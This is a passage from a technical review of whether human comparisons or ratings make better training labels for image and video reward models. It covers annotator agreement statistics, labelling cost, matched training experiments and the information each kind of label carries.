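P_o is the raw agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the options are equally common, 70 percent agreement on two options gives κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40, and 60 percent agreement on three options gives κ = (0.60 − 0.33) / 0.67 = 0.40. Agreement is therefore the same after correcting for chance, although the raw figures differ by ten points.

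Chance agreement also rises when one label dominates, because P_e is the sum of the labels' squared shares. If 90 percent of labels are passes, P_e is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so 85 percent raw agreement gives a κ of only 0.17.

Krippendorff's α compares the observed disagreement D_o with the disagreement expected by chance D_e:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For unordered labels, α is nearly the same as κ. For ratings, α can treat 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. An α calculated this way isn't directly comparable to a κ that counts only exact matches as agreement.

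Kendall's W measures how closely several people's rankings agree. For m people and n images, it adds up the ranks each image received, and S is the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their average:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Identical rankings give 1. Unrelated rankings give about 1/m, so five people who ranked at random would still score about 0.2.

Many papers report none of these measures. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) surveyed 37 papers on image generation and found that 17 had no human evaluation.

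### Experts agreed more when comparing paintings

For PPAINT, the dataset of Chinese paintings described earlier, Zhao and colleagues had each of 15 experts rate the 50 paintings in one category and then compare 612 pairs of them. The table averages the results over the three categories and five qualities.

| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Average rank correlation between two experts | 0.739 | 0.621 |
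| Fleiss's κ on the same 612 pairs | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Correlation of one expert's ranking with the full panel's | 0.860 | 0.791 |
| Correlation of three experts' ranking with the full panel's | 0.947 | 0.910 |

Kendall's W was higher for comparisons than for ratings in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. However, W alone is not a fair test, because each expert's ranking from comparisons uses about 24 judgements per painting, compared with one for the ranking from ratings. Averaging more judgements removes more random error.

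To control for this, Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's ratings into a win, a loss or a tie on the same 612 pairs, so that both methods had the same three possible outcomes. Experts still agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them, with a κ of 0.373 against 0.306, and agreement was higher for comparisons in 12 of the 15 combinations. The gap looks much larger before this conversion because all five experts gave the same rating to only 5.7 percent of paintings, but much of that difference comes from having five options instead of three.

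The second control varied the number of experts. With one, three or four experts, rankings from comparisons were closer to the full panel's ranking than rankings from ratings were. With one expert removed, the correlation was 0.975 for comparisons and 0.953 for ratings.

The order of the tasks may have helped the comparisons, because the experts always rated the paintings first and compared them after a two-day break, when they already knew them. The ratings may also have benefited, because the experts could consult reference paintings for each level the whole time they were rating, which many annotation projects don't offer.

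The experts used the rating scale very differently. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings at the extremes of 1 or 5 ranged from 10 to 81 percent. The paintings may explain part of this spread, because experts in different categories saw different ones. An expert who is equally strict with every painting doesn't lower W or the κ in the table, since both depend only on how one person orders the paintings. These measures therefore leave out differences in how people use the scale, which are a large part of the problem with ratings when a reward model learns from images that different people rated.

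When comparing paintings, some experts never called a tie, while one did so in 25.7 percent of pairs. Every expert chose painting A more than half the time, and one chose it 70 percent of the time, which could indicate a bias towards one side of the screen. Individual experts were fairly consistent, giving the same answer 78 to 93 percent of the time when they saw a pair again. Preference cycles were rare in this dataset, as at most 4.5 percent of an expert's choices among three paintings contradicted a single ranking.

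### Annotators agreed more on single videos

Lian and colleagues found the reverse when they built SoliReward, their reward model for generated video. Five annotators labelled a subset of the data both by giving single videos a pass or fail and by comparing videos. They agreed more on the pass/fail labels (77.3 percent raw agreement, α of 0.494) than on the comparisons (54.7 percent, α of 0.352).

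The 23-point gap in raw agreement exaggerates the difference in consistency, because the two tasks had different numbers of options. The reported κ values of 0.493 and 0.349 imply chance agreement of about 55 percent for the pass/fail labels and 30 percent for the comparisons. With three options, chance agreement can't fall below 33 percent, so if Lian and colleagues calculated both figures in the usual way, their comparison task must have had at least four possible answers, such as two grades of preference in each direction. The paper doesn't list the answers. It also doesn't give the number of videos, so it is hard to tell how precise the result is. κ is still 0.14 higher for the pass/fail labels, a larger gap than in PPAINT, where it was 0.07 higher for comparisons.

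### Agreement in other datasets

For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 pairs of generated images from 40 prompts. Two annotators agreed on 65.3 percent of pairs, and two of the researchers agreed on 71.2 percent. If people choose each option equally often, these figures correspond to a κ of about 0.31 and 0.42. The annotators had already passed a test of their agreement with the researchers, so untrained people might agree less.

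Ma and colleagues also screened the annotators for HPDv3. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs and reached 80 percent agreement. Each candidate then had to match the artists' verdict on at least 16 out of 20 of these pairs. Someone guessing would pass less than 1 percent of the time, but someone who matched the artists 80 percent of the time would fail 37 percent of the time. The test therefore selects people who share the artists' taste as well as people who are careful.

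Average agreement in HPDv3 was 76.5 percent, compared with 59.9 percent in the earlier HPDv2. Ma and colleagues credit their annotation process for the increase, but the images also changed. HPDv3 added high-quality photographs and newer generators but still included much weaker ones, so more of its pairs probably had an obvious winner.

Raw agreement was higher still for VisionReward, whose annotators agreed on 89.3 percent of yes/no answers about images and about the same share for videos. Xu and colleagues gave the annotators written definitions and more than ten examples for each judgement. However, the yes/no answers come from grades, which makes agreement easier. If one person grades an image's clarity "clear" and another grades it "ordinary", they disagree on the grade but agree on three of the four resulting answers. Many questions may also have had one dominant answer. If 90 percent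 of the answers were yes, 89.3 percent agreement would correspond to a κ of about 0.41, compared with 0.79 if yes and no were equally common.

Ratings of generated videos range from almost no agreement to very good agreement. In *VideoScore*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had people rate videos as bad, average or good on five qualities. In a trial with 100 videos, raters matched on 78.7 percent of the ratings for visual quality, but κ was only 0.088. Both numbers are possible if nearly 90 percent of the ratings were the same grade, because raters would then match about 77 percent of the time by chance. The raters hardly agreed on which videos deserved a different grade. Lian and colleagues cite the κ of 0.088 as evidence against ratings with several levels, but in the same trial κ was 0.562 for consistency over time.

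Agreement was higher with a finer scale in *VideoScore2* (2025), where trained annotators rated videos from 1 to 5 and reached an α between 0.78 and 0.92 in small trials of 30 videos each. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) reports an α of 0.744 for combined 1–5 ratings of videos, after additional annotators reviewed the most disputed ones.

| Source | Judgement | Raw agreement (%) | Chance-corrected agreement |
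|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (ImageReward) | Comparison of generated images | 65.3 | κ about 0.31, estimated |
| Ma and colleagues (HPDv3) | Comparison of mostly generated images | 76.5 | Not reported |
| Zhao and colleagues (PPAINT) | Comparison of paintings | Not reported | α 0.373 |
| Lian and colleagues (SoliReward) | Comparison of videos | 54.7 | α 0.352 |
| Lian and colleagues (SoliReward) | Pass/fail on single videos | 77.3 | α 0.494 |
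| Xu and colleagues (VisionReward) | Yes/no answers on single images | 89.3 | Not reported |
| He and colleagues | Ratings of videos from 1 to 3 | 57.0 to 91.3 | κ −0.09 to 0.57 |
| *VideoScore2* | Ratings of videos from 1 to 5 | Not reported | α 0.78 to 0.92 |

### Why the results differ

PPAINT and SoliReward differ in how close the two items in a pair were, how fine the rating scale was, whether the question concerned fact or taste, and how they handled ties in comparisons. No experiment varied these one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain.

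A simple model shows how much agreement can depend on how close the compared videos are in quality. Suppose each annotator sees a video's true quality plus a random error with a variance of 0.5. True quality has a variance of 1 across all videos, half of it between prompts and half between videos from the same prompt, and everything is normally distributed. Two annotators who mark single videos as above or below average then agree 73 percent of the time. When they compare two videos from the same prompt, they agree only 67 percent of the time, because the differences are smaller. The corresponding κ values are 0.46 and 0.33, close to those from SoliReward.

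The result reverses if annotators differ in strictness and the pairs are less alike. Adding an offset for each annotator's strictness, with a variance of 0.5, lowers agreement on single videos to 67 percent. The offset cancels out in a comparison, so agreement on pairs from different prompts stays at 73 percent. PPAINT's pairs were probably also less alike and so easier to compare, since Zhao and colleagues chose good, medium and poor paintings for every category.

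Evidence from generated images also suggests that close pairs cause disagreement. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), three people compared sets of images from two systems. The researchers found that both systems had produced relevant images for prompts on which all three disagreed.

How fine the scale is seems to matter less than one might expect. The same study recorded how strongly people preferred one set, then recalculated agreement using only the direction of the preference. On its three groups of prompts, κ went from 0.57 to 0.56, from 0.58 to 0.62 and from 0.33 to 0.41. *VideoScore2* also shows that trained people can agree when they rate on a five-point scale. But such a scale creates ties, and different experts may tie different pairs. A pass/fail label avoids disagreement about grades partly by recording less, so two annotators can agree that both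 videos pass and still disagree about which is better.

A written rule can replace a direct comparison more easily when annotators judge fact than when they judge taste. SoliReward's annotators looked for specific faults, such as distorted limbs, flickering or objects that ignored gravity. A shared rule for such faults reduces differences in strictness between annotators, which removes one of the main advantages of comparing. PPAINT's experts judged taste, and comparing helped them most on overall quality and artistic conception and least on colour. Annotators can still disagree on factual questions, though. When He and colleagues asked whether videos were consistent with common sense and factual knowledge, agreement (κ) was 0.27 in the first trial and −0.09 in the second.

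Allowing ties spares people from guessing on close pairs, and Kirstain and colleagues got their best agreement on generated images when they did so. But each person has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie, so personal standards become a problem again. If one expert never calls a tie and another calls one on a quarter of the same pairs, they disagree on at least that quarter. In PPAINT, experts who called more ties agreed less with the rest of the panel.

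### Time and cost per judgement

People can choose between two images in a few seconds. In *Finding the Subjective Truth* (2024), which collected 2 million votes on image generators, a session of up to three comparisons took 12.5 seconds on average. A session with two questions about which image matched the prompt better took about 15 seconds. For two example pairs reported by Ma and colleagues, annotators took an average of 5.7 and 9.6 seconds.

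More detailed judgements take longer. According to *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024), checking an image against each word of its prompt took about 30 seconds more than giving one rating from 1 to 5. For VideoScore, 20 people each rated roughly 1,700 videos on five qualities, and the full set of 33,600 took about four weeks.

In PPAINT, the same experts rated paintings and compared pairs of them, so the two tasks can be compared directly. Each expert's median time was between 12 and 46 seconds to rate a painting and between 21 and 28 seconds to compare a pair, covering all five qualities in both cases. The time per judgement was similar, but there were far more pairs than paintings, so the ratings took about 7 expert-hours in total and the comparisons about 108. Zhao and colleagues could probably have used fewer pairs. When they tested this with a VLM's comparisons in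 place of the experts', the rankings had almost stopped changing well before 612 pairs.

For the same money, a developer could hire more raters. Three experts' ratings of 50 paintings took about 1.4 hours in total, and their combined ranking had a correlation of 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. One expert's comparisons took about 7 hours, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. These correlations measure how stable each method is, not how close its ranking is to the paintings' true order, so they don't show which ranking is better. But the results suggest that the higher agreement of comparisons in PPAINT took much more expert time.

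## Experiments that train the same reward model on each kind of data

High agreement between annotators doesn't guarantee a good reward model. A more direct test is to train the same network once on comparisons and once on ratings, and compare the results. When Liu and colleagues did this for generated video, comparisons worked better. When Xu and colleagues did it for generated images, while developing Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, they preferred ratings. Of two studies on language models, one found almost no difference and the other found that ratings worked far better. These experiments also differ in many ways besides the kind of label.

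### What a fair test holds fixed

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) set three conditions for a fair test on language models. Both kinds of label must cover the same prompts and answers. People must give each kind directly, so ratings converted into pairs don't count as comparisons. The labels must be accurate enough to learn from, because very noisy labels could leave both models near chance and hide any difference.

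The same annotators should also do both tasks and answer the same question in each. If they compare images on overall quality but rate them only on sharpness, the two reward models will differ whatever the label format. The models should also share a backbone and a form, so that both judge pairs or both score single images. In *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a project on generated driving scenes, a pairwise judge ordered 95 percent of test pairs correctly and a pointwise scorer 91 percent. Both had learned from comparisons, so the result compares forms of model rather than kinds of label.

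An equal labelling budget is harder to define. Four images can supply four ratings or six comparisons, and the six comparisons usually cost more to collect. In the painting experiment described earlier, a rating and a comparison took about the same time, so equal numbers of each would have cost roughly the same.

The choice of test also affects which reward model looks better. Preference accuracy favours a model trained on comparisons, because it measures what the Bradley–Terry loss optimises, while correlation with held-out ratings favours a model trained on ratings. A more neutral test is to train the same generator with each reward model and ask people which images they prefer, without telling them which reward model was used. This comes closest to what developers care about, but it is expensive, and two runs of reinforcement learning can differ by chance.

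### Comparisons did better on generated video

For VideoReward, Liu and colleagues had 12 generators make 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts, and combined the videos into 182,000 pairs. Three annotators compared the videos in each pair on visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt, and a reviewer settled disagreements. The same annotators rated each video from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues then trained a 2-billion-parameter VLM separately on the comparisons, with the Bradley–Terry loss, and on the ratings, with squared error.

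They repeated this with growing portions of the data and tested both models on held-out comparisons. Both improved with more data, and the model trained on comparisons did better at every data size. The table shows the results on two separate benchmarks. The first four rows use 26,457 pairs of videos from recent generators, and the last uses GenAI-Bench, which has 1,891 pairs of short videos from mostly older generators.

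| Judgement | Tied pairs (%) | Ratings, no ties | Plain Bradley–Terry, no ties | Ratings, with ties | Plain Bradley–Terry, with ties | Tie model, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | About 42 | 70.2 | 72.6 | 58.4 | 61.2 | 61.5 |
| Visual quality | About 47 | 73.6 | 77.1 | 54.2 | 52.3 | 60.5 |
| Motion quality | About 59 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 61.2 | 59.4 | 64.6 |
| Match to prompt | About 37 | 71.0 | 71.6 | 52.6 | 53.1 | 53.6 |
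| Overall, GenAI-Bench | At most 34 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 48.3 | 47.7 | 48.3 |

The shares of tied pairs are estimates based on the accuracy of random scores. If more than a third of pairs are ties, random scores are most accurate when every pair is counted as a tie, so their best accuracy equals the share of ties.

Without ties, comparisons lead by 2.4 points overall, but the lead ranges from 0.1 points on GenAI-Bench to 7.9 points on motion quality. Across all the rows, the lead grows with the share of ties. This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation that people can often choose between two videos they would rate the same. Where ties are common, the differences in the remaining pairs are probably small too, so a five-point scale would hide more of them. But five results are too few to establish the pattern, and the judgements differ in other ways.

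When the evaluation counts ties, the model trained on ratings beats the plain Bradley–Terry model on visual and motion quality. Equal ratings train a model to give two videos similar scores, which the plain Bradley–Terry loss does not do. The tie model is also trained to do this, and it beats the model trained on ratings in all four rows for recent videos. Part of the apparent effect of the label type therefore depends on whether the loss uses all the labels.

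The test still favours comparisons, since annotators gave no ratings for the benchmark of recent videos. Liu and colleagues did have ratings for their validation videos, so they could also have tested against ratings. The amounts of data differed too. If annotators rated each video once, there were nearly 70 percent more comparisons (182,000) than ratings. Since Liu and colleagues trained their generator only with the reward model that had learned from comparisons, the experiment can't show which labels lead to better videos.

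### Ratings did better in training an image generator

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Xu and colleagues trained the same VLM architecture on ratings and on comparisons, then used each reward model to train their image generator. They looked at the results and found that the reward model trained on ratings led to better visual quality, finer texture and fewer artefacts. They then used ratings for all the VLM-based reward models in the final system, including those for image editing.

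According to Xu and colleagues, the experiment isolates the effect of the training method, because both datasets cover aesthetic quality and texture and draw on the same pool of generators. But the datasets differ in at least two other ways. The prompts for the rated images came from portrait photographs, and Xu and colleagues describe no such selection for the compared images. The annotators also followed different rules. They rated images for quality (properties such as clarity, lighting and texture) and fidelity (correct structure and no artefacts). When comparing images, they had to consider first how well each image matched the prompt, then distortions, then texture, and finally aesthetic appeal.

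These rules can put the same images in opposite orders. Among the four bicycle images described earlier, B is dull but wins the comparison because it matches the prompt. C is attractive and gets the higher rating, despite having a green door instead of a blue one, because neither quality nor fidelity includes matching the prompt. A generator trained on the ratings should therefore produce more attractive images than one trained on the comparisons, even if the format of the labels made no difference.

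Xu and colleagues point out that good generators usually follow the prompt and avoid distortions, and the comparison then depends on texture and appeal. This would make the problem smaller, but they don't report how many such pairs there are. If the remaining comparisons depend mostly on how well the images follow the prompt, they teach the reward model something that the ratings leave out.

The published evidence is a figure with images for three prompts: an autumn hillside, a lighthouse at dawn and a doctor in a clinic. Xu and colleagues give no human votes, preference accuracies or dataset sizes for this comparison, so readers cannot tell how large or reliable the difference is.

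They credit the result to the extra information in ratings, which record how good an image is and not only which of two is better. However, their training method is based on GRPO, which removes the zero point and the unit of the scores, and these are the main things that ratings add. Ratings could still help through the spacing of scores within a group, but testing this would require ratings and comparisons of the same images, made under the same rules.

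### One set of ratings and two losses in image editing

In image editing, a model receives an image and an instruction, such as "make the door blue". *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model for this task on 9,557 combinations of image and instruction, each with seven edited versions. One expert rated each version from 1 to 4 on how well it followed the instruction and on visual quality.

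Wu and colleagues describe their dataset as more than 200,000 preference pairs. Seven images form 21 pairs, so 9,557 sets of seven form 200,697, and the pairs evidently come from the ratings. The experiment therefore compares two losses on the same human judgements and does not test whether annotators should rate images or compare them.

The pair loss did much better than regression. Its accuracy was 64.0 percent against 49.6 percent on the editing part of GenAI-Bench, and 59.5 percent against 42.4 percent on AURORA-Bench, another test of image editing. On ImagenHub, which has human ratings instead of comparisons, its rank correlation was 0.36 against 0.13. Its advantage therefore can't come only from testing on comparisons.

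The regression model was a weak baseline, however. The VLM it started from had a correlation of 0.19 on ImagenHub before training on these ratings. On Wu and colleagues' own benchmark, the score fell from 29.8 percent before training to 22.7 percent after. Training on about 67,000 expert ratings should not make a model worse at predicting expert judgements, so something probably went wrong in the regression training. Differences in strictness between experts could have contributed, because they affect regression but cancel out when one expert rates both images in a pair.

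The earlier SoliReward experiment also applied two losses to one set of labels and found a gap of only 2.5 points. Scores depend on design details too. *EditReward* tested four versions of the pair loss, which scored from 59.6 to 64.0 percent on GenAI-Bench and differed in their output layers and in how they combined the two qualities.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same text

The best-matched data come from research on language models. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, annotators read a prompt with two answers and rated each answer on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not call a tie, but they could reject both answers. Most pairs had three to five annotators.

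Wang and colleagues removed pairs on which people disagreed strongly or had no clear preference on average, which left 6,766 comparisons for training. The ratings cover about 20,000 answers, two for each of about 10,000 prompts. All the models below started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, and their accuracies were measured on RewardBench.

| Training data and loss | Accuracy (%) |
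|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness, squared error | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities, squared error | 92.4 |
| Comparisons, plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| Ratings, then weighted pairs made from ratings | 92.9 |
| Weighted comparisons, then ratings | 92.2 |

The weighted loss multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss by the strength of the preference:

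L = −m log σ(r_w − r_l)

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting m from the score gap inside the logistic function, but this gave no improvement over the plain loss. If the preferred answer is much better and leads by one point, the subtraction gives a loss of 2.13 even though the order is right. The weighted loss gives 0.94.

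With the best loss for each, the models trained on ratings and on comparisons differ by 0.3 points on RewardBench, or about nine of its 2,985 questions. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose among saved versions of each model, so a difference this small means little. They conclude that the format matters less than whether the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. The score for comparisons fell by 1.2 points when the loss ignored how strong each preference was.

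The two kinds of label also complemented each other. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. Training on ratings and then on real comparisons raised accuracy to 93.7 percent, while pairs made from the ratings gave no gain. Training in the reverse order did worse, probably because the comparison model's scores ranged from about −35 to 5, while the ratings ranged only from 0 to 4.

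Real comparisons also worked better than converted ratings when Wang and colleagues trained a language model directly on pairs, without a reward model. The model's score on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers with those of a fixed opponent, rose from 38.1 percent to 40.4 percent with real comparisons and fell to 32.6 percent with converted ratings.

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, used the same two datasets to train 40 smaller language models, with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. Ratings gave the better result for 37 of them, and the average lead was 13 points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B reached 83.2 percent with ratings and 68.7 percent with comparisons.

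Many of the models barely learned from the comparisons. The largest, Falcon3-10B, reached 85.9 percent with ratings but 57.7 percent with comparisons, where guessing gives 50. Ahrabian and colleagues report more overfitting and instability with the Bradley–Terry loss, although they searched for a suitable learning rate for each model. They also used the plain loss, which ignores the strength of a preference, and made one pass over the comparisons but two over the ratings. The ratings included five numbers for each of about 20,000 answers, or about 100,000 numbers, while the comparisons included 6,766 choices. A small model may need more than 6,766 choices to learn from comparisons.

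Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks as models get stronger, which would fit the near tie at 70 billion parameters. Their results give this little support. The four models that did best with ratings had gaps of 16, 10, 28 and 23 points, which are on the whole larger than the average. The different loss may explain the near tie just as well as the larger model size does.

### Why the results point in different directions

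| Experiment | Material | Better result | Difference | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Generated video | Comparisons | 2.4 points of accuracy | 182,000 comparisons, 108,000 rated videos |
| Xu and colleagues | Generated images | Ratings | Example images only | Prompts and annotation rules |
| Wu and colleagues | Edited images | Pair loss | 14.4 points on GenAI-Bench | Same ratings for both, weak regression model |
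| Wang and colleagues | Text | About equal | 0.3 points of accuracy | 6,766 comparisons, about 20,000 rated answers |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | Text | Ratings | 13 points of accuracy on average | Same data as Wang and colleagues, unstable training on comparisons |

The amount of data is one likely reason the results differ. Models trained on comparisons did better where comparisons outnumbered rated items, and models trained on ratings did as well or better where there were about three times as many rated answers as comparisons. The two largest differences were in the studies by Wu and colleagues and by Ahrabian and colleagues, and in both, the worse model hardly worked. These two results show that one method was harder to train in each setting, but they don't show which labels contain more information.

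The way people gave the ratings matters too. Wang and colleagues' annotators saw both answers to a prompt while rating them, so the same person applied the same standard to both. This removes much of the usual advantage of comparisons. Ratings of images would probably work less well if each image went to a different person, as often happens in large annotation projects.

Some findings from text should carry over to images more easily than the overall ranking of the two methods. As with text, people can prefer one of two images they rate equally, so comparisons made by people should add information to ratings, and pairs constructed from the ratings should add less. Recording how strong a preference is could also help, since most image datasets record only which image was preferred. The poor results with 6,766 comparisons are less relevant to developers who have hundreds of thousands of them.

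ImageRewardDB has much of the data needed for a fairer test on generated images, because its annotators rated the images for each prompt from 1 to 7 and then ranked them. A developer could train one copy of a VLM on the ratings and another on the rankings, use each to train a separate copy of the same generator, and ask new annotators which copy's images they prefer. The prompts and original annotators could not explain a difference, because they are the same for the ratings and the rankings.

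## What is lost when labels are few

In the last section, many small language models barely learned from 6,766 comparisons but did well with ratings of about 20,000 answers. How much a reward model loses when labels are scarce depends partly on how much information each label carries and partly on how well the network applies what it learns from one prompt to others.

### Bits per label

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A comparison without ties and a pass/fail label each have two possible answers, so each carries at most 1 bit. Allowing ties in a comparison raises the limit to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. Picking the best of four images gives at most 2 bits, and a rating from 1 to 5 gives at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits.

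Suppose a developer has ten images for one prompt. Rating them takes ten labels, which carry up to 23 bits. Comparing every pair takes 45 labels, but together these give at most 21.8 bits about the images' order, which is enough to identify one of the 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. If annotators never made mistakes, 22 well-chosen comparisons would establish the whole order, and the answers to the other 23 would follow from it.

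Real labels carry less information because people make mistakes. For ImageReward, two annotators agreed on 65.3 percent of pairs. If every pair has a right answer and the annotators make mistakes independently and equally often, each is right about 77.7 percent of the time. A comparison then carries only 0.23 bits. For ratings, suppose the five grades are equally common, and a rater gives the deserved grade 60 percent of the time and a neighbouring grade otherwise. A rating then carries 1.1 bits instead of 2.3, and even less if raters differ in strictness.

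The training method can discard still more information. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* that reducing a group of scored images to one winner and one loser ignores the other candidates and the size of the gap between the two scores.

### When comparing beats scoring

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argue in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that a direct human comparison can contain less error than one computed from ratings, because people don't compare two things by rating each and subtracting. Ratings are therefore not always the better choice, even though they can be sorted to get comparisons. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, a rule in information theory that no manipulation of data can add information to it, because people's direct comparisons are not computed from their ratings.

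They tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In each of seven experiments, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to give numbers or to compare. The table shows results from a fuller version of the work, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015). The error is the share of pairs that workers ordered wrongly. The last two tasks have no right answer, so their error is the share of answers on which workers disagreed.

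| Task | Error, comparing (%) | Error, computed from ratings (%) | Time, comparing (s) | Time, rating (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6 | 17 | 98 | 181 |
| Ages from photographs | 13 | 17 | 31 | 70 |
| Distances between cities | 17 | 20 | 84 | 144 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40 | 42 | 316 | 525 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20 | 29 | 66 | 134 |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44 | 42 | 251 | 342 |
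| Relevance of images to a search | 31 | 35 | 105 | 185 |

Comparing gave fewer errors than rating in six of the seven tasks, including the one closest to judging generated images, which asked how relevant images were to the search query "Internet". The size of the gaps is uncertain because the 2014 version gives some different figures, such as 46 percent instead of 20 percent for distance ratings. The times are for whole tasks, and the comparison version grouped the questions into pairs, so workers may have saved time partly by giving fewer answers.

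A more accurate label can still be the worse choice if it carries less information. To weigh the two, Shah and colleagues assume that each of d images has a true quality between −B and B. A rating is this quality plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ_c. In a comparison, the annotator perceives the difference in quality with an error of standard deviation σ and reports only which image seems better. If n labels are spread evenly, the best achievable squared error per image, in the worst case, is

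Ratings: σ_c² × d/n

Comparisons: between b₁σ² × d/n and b₂σ² × d/n

The factors b₁ and b₂ depend only on B and σ. Since d/n appears in both lines, collecting more labels reduces the error at the same rate for both. If there are enough labels for the formulas to apply, the better choice therefore depends on the size of the errors and the range of quality, but not on the number of images or labels.

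The bounds are too wide to settle most real cases. In the 2014 version, b₂ is at least 80 and b₁ at most 0.0002. The theory therefore guarantees an advantage for comparisons only if σ_c is at least nine times σ, and for ratings only if σ_c is less than about a seventieth of σ.

When images are nearly equal in quality and there are many labels, comparing all pairs gives a squared error of about 0.79σ² × d/n, so comparisons are more accurate than ratings if their noise, σ, is less than 1.13 times the rating noise, σ_c. If people compared images by silently rating both, σ would be √2 × σ_c, or about 1.41σ_c, and ratings would be more accurate. Comparisons do worse when images differ greatly, because an obvious result shows little about the size of the gap.

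Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values in three tasks from the answers of five workers at a time. Comparisons roughly halved the squared error for distances, from 0.330 to 0.168, and reduced it from 0.508 to 0.444 for piano notes. The two methods had about the same error for spelling mistakes. Comparisons gave the better ranking in all three tasks. Shah and colleagues advise developers to collect a few labels of each kind on items with known answers and measure the errors before choosing. Questions of taste have no known answers, so a developer working with images would have to rely on agreement between annotators or on repeated judgements by the same person.

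### The comparison graph

The choice of pairs that annotators compare matters as well as the number. In a comparison graph, each image is a point and each compared pair is a line between two points. If a chain of lines connects every image to every other, the comparisons determine all the scores up to one shared constant. If the graph is in separate pieces, each piece has its own constant, as described earlier for images from different prompts.

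Even a connected graph can be inefficient. When annotators report the size of the difference, the total squared error is proportional to σ² × tr(L†)/n, where L is a matrix that records how often each pair is compared, L† is its pseudo-inverse, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the error of ordinary comparisons depends on the graph in the same way. The table applies this formula to four graphs with the same number of comparisons, spread evenly over the lines.

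| Shape of the graph | Relative error, 10 images | Relative error, 50 images |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair compared | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Every image compared with one central image | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Two fully compared halves joined by one pair | 2.5 | 7.7 |
| A chain, with each image compared only with its neighbours | 3.7 | 17 |

Errors add up along a chain, and in the graph with two halves, any comparison between the halves depends on a single pair. For ordinary comparisons, Shah and colleagues proved that the first two shapes are among the best as the number of images grows, and that the chain and the graph with two halves are worse. In three experiments with Mechanical Turk workers, comparing all pairs generally gave the lowest error and the chain the highest.

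Expanders are also among the best graphs for choosing which pairs to compare. In an expander, each image appears in only a few pairs, but no large group of images is nearly cut off from the rest. An expander on d images needs a number of different pairs proportional to d, while the complete graph, which compares every pair, needs d(d − 1)/2. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend expanders when labels are few.

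The datasets used to train image reward models differ widely in how their comparisons connect images. Annotators usually compare only images made from the same prompt, so ImageRewardDB consists of at least 8,878 groups of images with no comparisons between them. Pick-a-Pic replaces only the losing image after each comparison, so its comparisons form a star when one image keeps winning and a chain when each new image wins.

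*Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) counts 959,040 pairs and 1,029,802 combinations of prompt and image in Pick-a-Pic's second version, so each image appears in fewer than two pairs on average. The lower count of 851,293 pairs in *FestDPO* probably leaves out ties. Connecting n images through comparisons takes at least n − 1 pairs, so these images must form at least 1,029,802 − 959,040 = 70,762 separate groups. *FestDPO* counts only 58,960 prompts, so it seems that even images from the same prompt are not always connected.

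### What a reward model learns across prompts

If every image had its own independent score, most of these comparisons would be almost useless, because a single judgement of a pair pushes the gap between its two scores towards infinity. Shah and colleagues also prove that the worst-case error has no upper limit unless one assumes a limit B on how good or bad an image can be.

A reward model needs far less data per image because training on one comparison also changes the scores of similar images. If people reject a picture with a distorted hand, the model can learn to give lower scores to other pictures with distorted hands.

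A prompt with only one image gives no same-prompt pair, but a rating of that image can still train the reward model. This matters when images are expensive to generate or come from users who made only one. Cross-prompt pairs, described earlier, can also use these images if the images' labels share a common standard.

Xu and colleagues measured how ImageReward's preference accuracy grew with the size of the training set. They appear to measure size in prompts, since the full set has just over 8,000 prompts, with about 15 pairs each.

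| Training set | BLIP backbone (%) | CLIP backbone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63.07 | Not reported |
| 2,000 | 63.18 | Not reported |
| 4,000 | 64.71 | 61.87 |
| 8,000 | 65.14 | 62.98 |

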